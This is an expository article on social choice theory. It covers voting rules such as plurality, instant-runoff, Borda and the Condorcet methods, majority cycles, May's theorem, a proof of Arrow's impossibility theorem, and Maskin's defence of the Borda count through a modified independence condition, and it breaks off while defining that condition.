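# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the search for the best voting method

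## Ballots, voting rules and majority cycles

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that combine the preferences of many people into one collective decision. Its modern form dates from 1950, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings into a group ranking meets all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. In the 1780s, two French scholars, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, had already disagreed about how to choose among several candidates, and theorists still argue over the two approaches named after them.

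In most of this theory, a ballot is a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst. A profile is the full list of voters' ballots in one election. A voting rule assigns every profile a winner, or several if there is a tie. A social welfare function turns every profile into one group ranking of all the candidates, which may include ties. Voters sometimes misreport their preferences to get a better result, but researchers usually assume honest rankings when they compare rules.

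### The main rules

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. It is by far the most widely used method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Voting Methods*. Instant-runoff voting, also known as the Hare rule or ranked-choice voting, also starts by counting first places. If no candidate has more than half of them, the rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it, and repeats until someone has a majority.

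The Borda count uses the whole ballot. With three candidates, each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last; with m candidates, the points run from m − 1 down to 0. The candidate with the most points wins. Borda and plurality are both positional scoring rules, which give each place on the ballot a fixed number of points and elect the candidate with the highest total. A lower place never gets more points than a higher one. With three candidates, plurality gives 1 point to the first choice and 0 to the other two.

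Other rules begin with head-to-head comparisons. For any two candidates x and y, one counts the ballots that place x above y and the ballots that place y above x. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in these majority comparisons, and a Condorcet loser is one who loses to every other. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Such methods differ only in what they do when there is none:

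- Copeland's rule gives each candidate a score equal to its head-to-head wins minus its head-to-head losses, and elects the highest score.
- Ranked pairs lists the head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts them in that order, skipping any victory that would complete a circle with those it has already accepted. The accepted victories form a ranking, and its top candidate wins.
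- Kemeny's rule tests every possible group ranking. For each one it counts disagreements, one for every voter and every pair of candidates whom that voter ranks the other way round. The ranking with the fewest disagreements is the group ranking, and its top candidate wins. Boutilier, in *CSC2534 Lecture11*, describes this count as the sum of the Kendall distances between the group ranking and the ballots.

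The Borda count, like these rules, can be computed from head-to-head contests. A ballot gives a candidate one Borda point for each rival ranked lower, so a candidate's Borda total equals the number of votes they receive across all their head-to-head contests. Copeland's rule uses only who won each contest, while the Borda count adds up the votes.

### Two elections in which the rules disagree

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

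| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

Plurality elects A, with 40 first places. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, who has only 25, and transfers those ballots to B, who then beats A by 60 to 40. C beats A head-to-head by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, so C is the Condorcet winner and every Condorcet method elects C. The Borda count also elects C, with 125 points to 95 for B and 80 for A.

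Each of the three candidates therefore wins under some familiar rule, although the ballots never change. Plurality does worst here by most standards, because it elects A, who loses to both rivals by 60 to 40 and is therefore the Condorcet loser. Borda complained in the eighteenth century that plurality can elect such a candidate. Instant-runoff cannot elect a Condorcet loser, because its winner must beat an opponent in the final count. It can still eliminate a broadly acceptable candidate early, as it does here with C, whom no voter ranks last.

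Borda and Condorcet agree on C, but they disagree in a second profile. In it, 60 voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40 and has a majority of first places, so plurality, instant-runoff and every Condorcet method elect A. The Borda totals are 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C, so Borda elects B. Every voter ranks B first or second, while 40 rank A last, and under Borda this broader support outweighs A's majority.

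Changing the points can fix this profile, but not every profile. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing, then A has 60 points and B has 40 + 60s, so B wins only when s is more than one third. Condorcet published an example in 1785 that no choice of points can fix. Of 81 voters, 30 rank A, B, C; 1 ranks A, C, B; 29 rank B, A, C; 10 rank B, C, A; 10 rank C, A, B; and 1 ranks C, B, A. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places. Any scoring rule that values a first place above a second therefore elects B, so no positional scoring rule is a Condorcet method.

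### Condorcet's paradox

A Condorcet winner need not exist. For example, voters might split into three equal groups, with the first ranking the candidates A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-to-one majorities then prefer A to B (the first and third groups), B to C (the first and second), and C to A (the second and third). Condorcet's paradox is that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when every voter's ranking is consistent.

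Whoever wins such an election, there is another candidate whom two thirds of the voters prefer to the winner. The proportion can be much larger. If ten voters rank ten candidates, and each voter after the first has the same ranking as the previous voter but with the last candidate moved to the top, then for every candidate there is another whom nine of the ten voters prefer.

In the three-group example, no rule can pick a single winner without favouring some candidate or voter. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A on every ballot, the first group's ranking becomes the second's, the second's becomes the third's, and the third's becomes the first's, so the number of ballots of each kind stays the same. If a rule that elected A before the renaming treats candidates alike, it must now elect B, but if it also treats voters alike, it must elect A again. A rule that treats both candidates and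 voters alike must therefore declare a three-way tie.

When the groups differ in size, some rules can use the margins of victory to break the cycle. If the groups have 40, 35 and 25 members, in the same order, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each candidate has one win and one loss, so Copeland's rule still gives a tie. Ranked pairs accepts B over C, with a margin of 50, then A over B, with a margin of 30, and skips C over A, whose margin is 20. The ranking is A, B, C. Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking, which has 120 disagreements with the ballots, against 130 for the next-best ranking, B, C, A.

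Both rules in effect overrule the narrowest majority. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, note that with three candidates, ranked pairs and Kemeny always choose from among the Minimax winners. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest. Here A's worst loss is by 20 votes, B's by 30 and C's by 50, so Minimax elects A. The Borda count again differs, electing B with 110 points to A's 105 and C's 85.

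The best-known argument against always electing a Condorcet winner also uses cycles. The mathematician Donald Saari takes Condorcet's 81 voters and sets aside two balanced blocs. One has ten voters for each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The other has one voter for each of A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. The candidates are symmetric within each bloc, so Saari holds that its ballots cancel. Of the 48 voters left, 20 rank A, B, C and 28 rank B, A, C, which makes B the natural choice. A beats B by one vote in the full electorate only because of the larger bloc, where 20 of the 30 voters prefer A to B.

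According to *Voting Methods*, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki later proved that no Condorcet method can always disregard such blocs. A defender of Condorcet can reject the premise that they should be disregarded, because those 20 voters do prefer A to B, and a vote between A and B alone would count them. The Condorcet winner is also stable in the sense that no challenger could defeat that candidate in a two-way majority vote. Theorists have not settled the dispute.

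### May's theorem for two candidates

None of this arises with two candidates, where plurality, instant-runoff, Borda and the Condorcet methods all reduce to majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth O. May showed that there is also a principled reason to use it. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered voters who each prefer x, prefer y or are indifferent, and group decisions that can be x, y or a tie. Majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

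- It is decisive: every profile leads to exactly one of the three results.
- It is egalitarian, or in the current term anonymous: exchanging ballots between voters never changes the result.
- It is neutral: if every voter's preference is reversed, so is the result.
- It is positively responsive: if x is winning or tied and one voter shifts towards x while the others stay put, x wins outright.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers of votes for x and for y matter. If the numbers are equal, reversing every ballot leaves them equal, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one indifferent voter then switches to x, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for x, and repeating the step shows that x wins with any larger lead. Neutrality gives the corresponding result for y.

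All four conditions are necessary. For each one, Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives a rule that breaks it but keeps the other three. Counting one voter's ballot twice breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for x breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie unless the voters are unanimous breaks positive responsiveness, and adopting both options when the votes are level breaks decisiveness. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains that if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent, a weaker condition can replace positive responsiveness: extra support must never hurt a candidate, and the rule must always name a single winner.

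May thought that the case of many options reduced to the case of two, since one could build the group's choice from its preferences over each pair. Arrow objected that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A majority cycle violates this property. Arrow added, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that with more than two options many methods, including plurality and the Borda count, satisfy all of May's conditions.

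Some familiar rules violate even the weaker condition that extra support never hurts a candidate. In an election with 17 voters, suppose 6 rank A, B, C; 5 rank C, A, B; 4 rank B, C, A; and 2 rank B, A, C. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C first, and A then beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A up to first place, B has only 4 first places and is eliminated instead of C. C then beats A by 9 to 8, so the extra support makes A lose.

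Singling out a rule for three candidates requires further conditions, and different conditions lead to different rules. Holliday and Pacuit add requirements about new voters and new candidates. One of them is that an extra voter who ranks a winning candidate first must not make that candidate lose. Together with May's conditions and two more technical ones, these requirements force the choice of a Minimax winner in every three-candidate election. In 1975, H. Peyton Young instead required that, if two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, the combined electorate should elect exactly those shared winners. With anonymity, neutrality and a continuity condition, this leaves only the positional scoring rules, and so excludes every Condorcet method. The old disagreement between Borda and Condorcet thus becomes one about which conditions matter, and Holliday and Pacuit leave that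 question open.

### Impartial culture

Constructed profiles show that rules can disagree, but not how often. Calculating the probability of an event such as a majority cycle requires an assumption about how ballots arise. The usual assumption, called impartial culture, is that each voter picks a ranking uniformly at random and independently of the others. With three candidates, each of the six possible rankings has probability 1/6.

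Impartial culture is a mathematical baseline that favours no candidate or voter in advance. This makes it convenient for comparing rules, but it does not describe real voters, whose preferences cluster. In a two-candidate election with a million voters, it implies a margin below 2,000 votes about 95% of the time, so landslides would practically never happen. The first profile above would also be extremely unlikely, since the chance that 100 such voters use only three of the six rankings is less than one in 10²⁸. Heilman, in *Designing Stable Elections*, points out that friends tend to share views and read similar news, so their votes are not truly independent, though he finds independence somewhat plausible for a large electorate as a whole.

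The clustering can make voting rules more likely to agree. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues analysed ballots from a variety of real elections and found that in many cases plurality, Borda and the Condorcet methods gave the same result.

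## What Arrow's theorem says and why it is true

Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied the properties of particular voting rules. Arrow instead started with a list of properties and looked for rules that have them all. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he proved that no such rule exists. He did the work as a graduate student, expanded it into a book in 1951, and restated the conditions in the book's second edition in 1963. Modern accounts use the 1963 conditions.

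### The statement

The theorem concerns a fixed, finite set of voters and a fixed set of at least three candidates. Ballots may contain ties, so three candidates allow 13 different rankings, and three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. The candidates can be any options that people can rank. Arrow mostly had in mind what he called social states, such as different distributions of goods and labour.

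The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions on a social welfare function in the form that has become standard:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking. It is complete if, for any two candidates, it puts one above the other or ties them. Transitivity, the property that a majority cycle violates, covers ties as well: if x ties with y and y with z, then x ties with z.
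- Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: no voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose preference for any x over any y always puts x above y in the group ranking, whatever the other ballots are.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five.

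IIA is the hardest condition to picture because it relates two different profiles. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In a second profile they rank B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Only the first voter has changed, by moving B above A. All three still rank A against C, and B against C, as they did before, so IIA requires the group's rankings of those pairs to stay the same. The Borda count violates this condition. In the first profile every candidate has 3 points, so A and C tie. In the second, A has 2 points and C has 3, so C ranks above A.

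The word "dictator" is also technical. In the encyclopedia's example, a man called Zelig sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of the person next to him. If the committee decides by majority, anything Zelig prefers has two votes and wins. He fits the definition of a dictator, although he only copies his neighbor. Unrestricted domain rules out such cases, because it includes profiles in which everyone else disagrees with Zelig. Under all five conditions, a dictator is someone who prevails even against unanimous opposition.

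### The versions of 1950 and 1963

Arrow's 1950 list had two other conditions in place of Pareto. Positive association requires that if x is above y in the group ranking, and some voters then move x up while changing nothing else, x stays above y. Non-imposition, which Arrow also called citizens' sovereignty, requires that for any two candidates x and y, some profile produces a group ranking with x above y.

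Non-imposition and positive association, together with IIA, imply Pareto. By non-imposition, the group ranks x above y in some profile. If x moves to the top of every ballot in that profile, positive association keeps x above y in the group ranking, and every voter now prefers x to y. By IIA, the group must then rank x above y in every other profile in which all voters prefer x to y, wherever the remaining candidates stand. The 1963 version is shorter because it assumes Pareto directly.

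The other change corrected a mistake. In 1950 Arrow required only that voters could rank some three of the alternatives in any way they liked, not that a rule handle every profile. The mathematician Julian Blau pointed out in 1957 that this is too weak, because the condition against dictators covers all the alternatives while the freedom to rank covers only three.

An example shows the gap. A town must rank three sites for a park, A, B and C, and two sites for a school, D and E. Voters may rank the parks in any order and the schools in any order, but they always agree on whether all the parks come before all the schools or the reverse. The town's rule puts the two kinds of site in the agreed order, then copies the first voter's ranking of the parks and the second voter's ranking of the schools. The result is always a ranking, the voters can rank A, B and C freely, and the rule meets IIA,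 positive association and non-imposition. Yet nobody is a dictator, because the first voter decides only the order of the parks and the second only the order of the schools.

Blau restored the theorem by strengthening the assumptions. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism as just but thought it did little damage to the essence of Arrow's argument. The example supports him, because one voter still dictates the ranking of the three parks, and Blau showed only that this voter need not dictate everything else. Arrow (1963), in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, kept his original text and added a commentary on the later literature, in which he adopted the unrestricted domain. That condition is stronger than the theorem needs. It is enough that voters can rank every set of three candidates freely. The example does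 not meet even this weaker condition, because nobody ever ranks a school between two parks.

### The proof

The usual proof is about which sets of voters can make the rule rank one option above another. A set of voters G is *decisive* for x over y if the rule ranks x above y whenever everyone in G prefers x to y, whatever the other voters prefer. G is *almost decisive* for x over y if the rule ranks x above y whenever everyone in G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x.

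Being almost decisive looks weaker than being decisive, because it covers only the case where everyone outside G opposes it. A badly designed rule might let G win in that case but lose when some opponents switch to its side. But being almost decisive is easy to detect. If G prevails in one profile where all its members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, IIA implies that it prevails in every such profile.

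The first step is to show that a set that is almost decisive for one pair of candidates is decisive for every pair. Suppose G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be a third candidate. Take any profile in which all members of G prefer x to z. The other voters may rank x and z as they like. Now change only the position of y. On the ballots of G's members, put y between x and z. On all other ballots, put y above both x and z. In the new profile:

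- The rule puts x above y, because G's members prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and G is almost decisive.
- The rule puts y above z, by Pareto, because every voter prefers y to z.
- The rule therefore puts x above z, by transitivity.

Moving y did not change how anyone ranks x against z, so by IIA the rule also put x above z in the original profile. The other voters' rankings of x and z were arbitrary, so G is fully decisive for x over z.

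A mirror-image argument shows that G is decisive for z over y. In any profile where G's members prefer z to y, we can move x between z and y on their ballots and below both on all the others. Every voter now prefers z to x, so the rule puts z above x. G prevails for x over y, so the rule also puts x above y, and therefore z above y.

If G is almost decisive for one pair, it is decisive for any pair formed by replacing either candidate with a third. Repeated replacement reaches every pair. Starting from x over y, we get x over z, then y over z, then y over x, then z over x. We can also return from x over z to x over y. If there are more than three candidates, the same replacements cover the others.

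The second step shows that a decisive set with two or more members always contains a smaller one. Divide G into two parts, neither of them empty, and consider this profile:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of G | x | y | z |
| Second part of G | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

All members of G prefer y to z, so the rule puts y above z. If the rule also puts x above z, the first part of G is almost decisive on its own, because everyone else prefers z to x. If the rule does not put x above z, then z is at least level with x, so y, which is above z, is also above x. Only the second part of G prefers y to x, so the second part is almost decisive on its own. In either case, one part is almost decisive for one pair, and by the first step it is decisive for every pair.

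The Pareto condition makes the whole electorate decisive. When a decisive group of two or more voters is divided in two, one of the parts is also decisive, and it can be divided again. Because the number of voters is finite, this process ends with a decisive group of one voter, who is a dictator. A rule that meets the other four conditions therefore violates non-dictatorship.

The profile in the table is Condorcet's cycle from the three-group example, with groups of any size. Majority rule illustrates the argument. With three voters, any two are decisive. Let G be the first two, with one voter in each part. Both rank y above z, so majority rule does too. Transitivity then requires the rule to let one of them prevail alone against the other two voters, on x against z or on y against x. Majority rule never does this, so it puts z above x and x above y, which produces a cycle. Any other rule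 that meets Pareto and IIA on every profile must also, at some point, either produce an inconsistent result or let a smaller set of voters prevail. If it always does the latter, power ends up with one person.

Only the last step of the proof requires a finite electorate. With infinitely many voters, the sets can keep shrinking without ever reaching a single voter, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules for infinite electorates meet all the conditions.

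Arrow's 1950 proof dealt with two voters and three candidates, though he stated the result for any number of voters. He used a chain of five profiles to show that if the first voter ever prevails over the second on one pair, the first voter prevails on every pair and is therefore a dictator. The theorem rules out dictators, so whenever the two voters disagree about a pair, the result must be a tie. Now let the first voter rank x, y, z and the second z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so x is above y. They disagree about y and z, so those two tie, which puts x above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so x and z must tie, which is a contradiction. Other proofs use different tools, including one based on Fourier analysis that also bounds how often cycles must occur.

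### Why every condition is needed

None of the conditions follows from the others, because for each one there is a rule that violates it but satisfies all the rest. In the table, pairwise majority ranks each pair of candidates by their head-to-head result and ties them if they get equal votes.

| Condition given up | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| At least three candidates | Majority rule between two candidates |
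| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority, used only for profiles in which it gives a transitive ranking |
| Complete and transitive group ranking | Pairwise majority, used for every profile |
| Pareto | The same fixed ranking, whatever the ballots |
| IIA | The Borda count, with candidates ranked by their points |
| Non-dictatorship | A copy of one voter's ranking |

Some of these rules are attractive and some are absurd. Arrow connected the fixed ranking with the view, which he called Platonic, that there is an objective social good independent of what anyone wants. The table omits some familiar rules because they break more than one condition. Plurality, used to rank candidates by their number of first places, breaks both Pareto and IIA. It breaks Pareto because if all voters rank z first, x second and y third, then x and y tie at zero although every voter prefers x to y. It breaks IIA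 because in the earlier election with 100 voters, B overtakes A if C's supporters move B up to first place, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

Of Arrow's conditions, Pareto can be weakened the most with the least effect. In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson replaced it with non-imposition alone, without adding positive association as Arrow had. He showed that any rule that meets the remaining conditions must have either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a voter whose every strict preference the group ranking reverses. Positive association therefore served only to exclude the inverse dictator in Arrow's original list. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) credits the result jointly to Wilson and to Murakami, who published a version in 1968.

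Wilson also considered rules that need not satisfy non-imposition. Under such a rule, the candidates fall into separate classes whose order is fixed in advance, and each class has a dictator or an inverse dictator. The fixed ranking in the table is the extreme case, in which every class has one candidate.

*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (2009) shows that if neither the ballots nor the group ranking may contain ties, exactly 2n rules for n voters meet IIA, transitivity and non-imposition. Of these, n copy one voter's ranking and n reverse it. Pareto rules out the ones that reverse a ranking, leaving only the dictatorships. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* therefore presents Arrow's theorem as a characterisation of dictatorship, much as May's theorem characterises majority rule for two candidates.

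Ties complicate this. Arrow remarked that a dictator who is indifferent between x and y will presumably leave the choice to others, and *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) examines how those others may decide. They can't always settle the dictator's ties by majority, because if the dictator is indifferent among all three candidates and the others form Condorcet's cycle, the result is a cycle. A method that does work is to let a second voter break the first voter's ties, a third voter break the ties that remain, and so on.

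### The theorem as a statement about cycles

Most proofs assume a transitive result and find a dictator. One can also assume there is no dictator and look for a profile in which transitivity fails, which brings the theorem closer to Condorcet's paradox. The economist D'Antoni did this for ballots without ties. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extended the method to ballots with ties and strengthened the conclusion.

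We can record the result for each pair of candidates as 0 or 1, depending on which candidate wins, or as a tie. For three candidates, the pairs are first against second, second against third, and third against first. Leaving ties aside, there are eight possible records. Six correspond to the possible rankings, and the other two, 000 and 111, are cycles. IIA means that each entry depends only on the voters' opinions on that pair.

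The argument centers on the profile from the decisive-group proof. It starts with a set of voters that can prevail against everyone else and contains no smaller set that can. The set has at least two members, since a single such voter would be a dictator. The argument divides the set in two and gives each part and the remaining voters a different one of the three rankings in the earlier table. The whole set prevails, so y is above z. Neither part can prevail alone, so z is above x and x is above y, which completes a cycle. This argument assumes that the rule treats all pairs alike and never produces a tie when no voter is indifferent, but Livson and Prokopenko show that a rule without these properties also produces a cycle.

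Livson and Prokopenko prove that any rule that meets unrestricted domain, Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship has at least one profile that produces a cycle through all the candidates. They build this profile by reusing the same three patterns of opinion for all the remaining pairs. Such a cycle leaves the group without a clear first choice, whereas a cycle among only three candidates might do little harm if a fourth is above all three.

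In their view, such a cycle removes all information about who is first, second and so on. That is true only if the information must come from a consistent ranking. In their four-candidate cycle, two candidates each beat two others, while the remaining two each beat only one. A method that counts wins, such as Copeland's rule, could still separate the first two from the other two. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one such profile exists, and such profiles could be very rare in real elections.

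A second paper, *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026), gives the paradox a geometric form, starting from a construction by the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov. With candidates 1, 2 and 3, there are six statements of the form "1 is above 2". Each statement is represented by a point, and each ranking by a triangle joining the three statements true in it. The six triangles fit together into a closed band, like a short cylinder. One rim passes through "1 above 2", "2 above 3" and "3 above 1", and the other passes through the three opposite statements, so each rim corresponds to one of the two possible cycles.

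If preferences must be transitive, the two cycles are equivalent, because each implies every ranking statement and its opposite. For example, 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 together imply 1 above 3, and further statements follow in the same way. Livson and colleagues therefore treat both cycles as one contradiction and glue the two rims together. The cycles run in opposite directions, so the rims must be glued with a twist. This turns the band into a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no distinct inside and outside, instead of the torus (the surface of a ring) that would form without the twist.

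The Klein bottle is non-orientable, meaning that a clockwise arrow that travels along certain loops comes back anticlockwise. This result depends on gluing the rims. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, where a cycle is acceptable, there is no contradiction and no reason to glue them, so the surface stays orientable.

For Arrow's theorem, Livson and colleagues use a variant in which each cycle is a filled triangle instead of a rim. Gluing the two triangles gives a different non-orientable surface, the real projective plane. They assign each rule a surface based on the results it can produce. A rule that meets Pareto can produce every ranking, because it must return any ranking that all voters submit. Its surface is the original band, which is orientable, if it never produces a cycle, and the projective plane if it sometimes does. Arrow's theorem becomes the statement that any rule that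 meets Pareto and IIA and has an orientable surface has a dictator.

Livson and colleagues describe this as a reformulation, not an independent proof. They must know whether a rule ever produces a cycle before they can tell which surface belongs to it, and they rely on the earlier theorem to determine this. The model connects voting paradoxes with a well-studied part of geometry, but it places no new limits on voting rules.

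### What does not follow

Arrow's theorem does not support the broad claim that opens Quanta Magazine's *How Voting Is Like a Klein Bottle* (2026), an article about this work: "Mathematically speaking, democracy is next to impossible."

The theorem does not imply that every election goes wrong, and it does not determine how often a rule fails. One bad profile is enough to refute a claim about all profiles, and the proof uses only a few special ones. Arrow wrote that the paradox "need not occur" under majority voting. In the earlier election with 100 voters, for instance, pairwise majority gives the consistent ranking C, B, A.

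Arrow's theorem does not imply that all voting rules are equally bad. Pairwise majority, the Borda count, a fixed ranking and a dictatorship each break one condition, but few people would consider them equally good. The theorem does not measure how important each condition is or how often a rule breaks it, so a rule that fails in one profile out of a billion counts as a failure just like a rule that fails in most of them.

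The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is incoherent. Arrow's theorem does count against one version of that idea, in which the people's will is a single ranking that a rule satisfying all of Arrow's conditions could derive from individual rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who reply that it is unreasonable to demand all of the conditions at once. Riker still valued elections because they allow voters to remove officials from power, which does not require a complete ranking of every option.

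Arrow called his conditions value judgments that people could question, and he thought the theorem left a choice about which to relax. In 1950 he chose to relax the domain condition. He still held that comparing the strength of different people's preferences has no meaning, and he wanted to keep a consistent group ranking, so the remaining option was to assume that people's values are similar enough to exclude the troublesome profiles.

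## Whether a third candidate should affect the ranking of two others

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the most controversial of Arrow's conditions. The others mostly exclude rules that few people would defend, such as dictatorship, but IIA excludes plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count. Its defenders hold that opinions about a third candidate should not affect how the group ranks two others. Critics reply that a voter who ranks other candidates between two candidates probably cares more about the difference between those two, and that a good rule should take this into account.

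### Two similar ideas

IIA concerns two sets of ballots for the same candidates. People often confuse it with the idea that the winner should stay the same when a losing candidate withdraws, which concerns one set of ballots and two lists of candidates. Arrow himself confused the two when he illustrated IIA in his book with an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. Two voters rank A, B, C, D and a third ranks C, D, A, B. The Borda count gives A 7 points and C 5, so A wins. If B dies and officials recount the ballots without B, A and C tie with 4 points each. B's death changes the result, but this does not violate IIA, which never compares elections with different candidates.

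Neither condition implies the other. A rule that copies the first voter's ranking when three candidates run and the second voter's when two run meets IIA for each list of candidates, but a loser's withdrawal can change the winner. Another rule could count Borda points once, with all candidates included, and then remove anyone who withdraws from the race from the finished group ranking. Under this rule a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner, but the rule violates IIA just as the ordinary Borda count does.

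In his 1950 theory of bargaining, the mathematician John Nash introduced a condition that later acquired the same name as Arrow's. It requires that the best agreement in a set remain the best in any smaller subset that contains it. Applied to elections, this means that the winner should still win if a losing candidate withdraws. Nash's own solution would violate Arrow's IIA, because it maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility and so depends on more than the order in which they rank the possible agreements.

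IIA does apply to withdrawal if a candidate who stays out of the race has the same effect as one whom every voter ranks last. The economist Eric Maskin adopts this convention in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024). It works for plurality, instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and pairwise majority, because under these rules a candidate ranked last on every ballot does not affect the order of the others. It does not work for a rule under which each ballot gives one point to every candidate except the last, because a candidate whom everyone ranks last then leaves all the others tied.

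### The case for IIA

The most common argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who cannot win but who change which of the others does. Maskin illustrates this with a simplified version of the 2016 Republican primaries, adapted from an article he wrote with the economist Amartya Sen:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
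| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Many of the primaries used plurality, under which Trump wins here with 40%. Yet 60% of the voters prefer Kasich to Trump. Kasich loses because he and Rubio split the votes of those who do not put Trump first.

Now suppose that the middle group moves Rubio from first place to last and ranks Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Then 60% of voters rank Kasich first and the rest rank him second, so almost any reasonable rule ranks him above Trump. No voter has changed their mind about Kasich and Trump, so a rule that meets IIA and ranks Kasich above Trump in this second profile must do the same in the first.

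Runoffs do not solve the problem. If the last two groups in the table trade sizes, Rubio has 35% of the first-place votes and Kasich has 25%. Kasich is then eliminated in the first round, and Trump beats Rubio by 65% to 35%. But if Rubio's supporters rank him last instead, Kasich wins in the first round with 60%.

A second argument is that IIA reduces the information that a group needs. To rank x against y, a rule that meets IIA needs only each voter's preference between the two. The Borda count also needs to take account of where voters rank the other options, so its ranking of x and y can depend on which other options someone thought to include. This is a particular difficulty in welfare economics, where the options may be all the possible ways of distributing a country's goods.

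IIA also gives voters fewer ways to vote strategically. Under a rule that meets it, a voter who wants x to finish above y cannot help x do so by misreporting their opinion of z. Under the Borda count, the same voter can help x by falsely ranking z above y.

### Evidence about strength of preference

Maskin accepts the argument about spoilers but thinks that IIA goes further than it needs to. His main example has two groups of voters:

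| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | x | z | y |
| 55% | y | x | z |

With 100 voters, x has 145 Borda points, y has 110 and z has 45, so the overall ranking is x, y, z. If the first group of voters moves z to last place, that group's ranking becomes x, y, z. The total for x is still 145, but y rises to 155 and z falls to 0, so the overall ranking becomes y, x, z. The Borda count has reversed the order of x and y although no voter has, which violates IIA.

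Maskin argues that the reversal is reasonable. No voter ranks z first in either profile, so z does not split the first-place votes. The position of z does suggest how much the first group cares about the choice between x and y. The gap between x and y is probably wider when z lies between them than when z lies below both.

He makes this precise with a model of an outside observer who sees a voter's ranking but not the voter's utilities, the numbers that measure how much the voter values each candidate. The observer treats the three utilities as random draws from an unknown joint distribution. The one assumption is that the distribution is exchangeable: swapping the candidates' names leaves it the same. This describes someone who must choose a voting rule before knowing who the candidates will be. It follows that

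E[|u(x) − u(y)| given that z is between x and y] > E[|u(x) − u(y)| given that z is not between them].

To see why, call the voter's three utilities h, m and l, from highest to lowest. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y is h − l. If z is last, the gap is h − m, and if z is first, it is m − l. Both are smaller than h − l. Exchangeability means that h, m and l have the same distribution in all three cases, so the average gap is also largest when z is in the middle.

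The two smaller gaps add up to h − l, and z is equally likely to be first or last, so the expected gap between x and y when z is first or last is half the expected gap when z is in the middle. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, for example, the expected gaps are 1/4 and 1/2. The Borda count uses the same ratio, because a voter gives x a lead of one point over y if they are adjacent and two points if z is between them.

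But the ballot also shows whether z is first or last, and this could matter. Suppose a typical voter has one clear favourite, with utilities of 10, 1 and 0. The gap is 9 between first and second, 10 between first and third, and only 1 between second and third. Points that matched these utilities would come close to plurality. Maskin replies that an observer who knows only that the distribution is exchangeable cannot tell whether the gap between first and second is larger than the gap between second and third, so the rule should treat them alike.

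Another difficulty is that the Borda count compares preferences across voters. One voter who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two voters who rank y one place above x. Nitzan and Nitzan object in *Balancing Democracy* that the utilities implied by Borda points are arbitrary and that the rule assumes every voter shares them. Maskin acknowledges that the Borda count makes these comparisons, but points out that none of his conditions mentions them and that they follow only from the conditions taken together. He prefers to infer intensity of preference from rankings because there is no reliable way to check utilities that voters state directly.

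### Modified IIA and the Borda theorem

Maskin's proposal, modified IIA, applies to two candidates x and y and two profiles. The group must rank x and y the same way in both profiles if each voter

- ranks x and y in the same order in both, and
- ranks the same number of other candidates between them in both.

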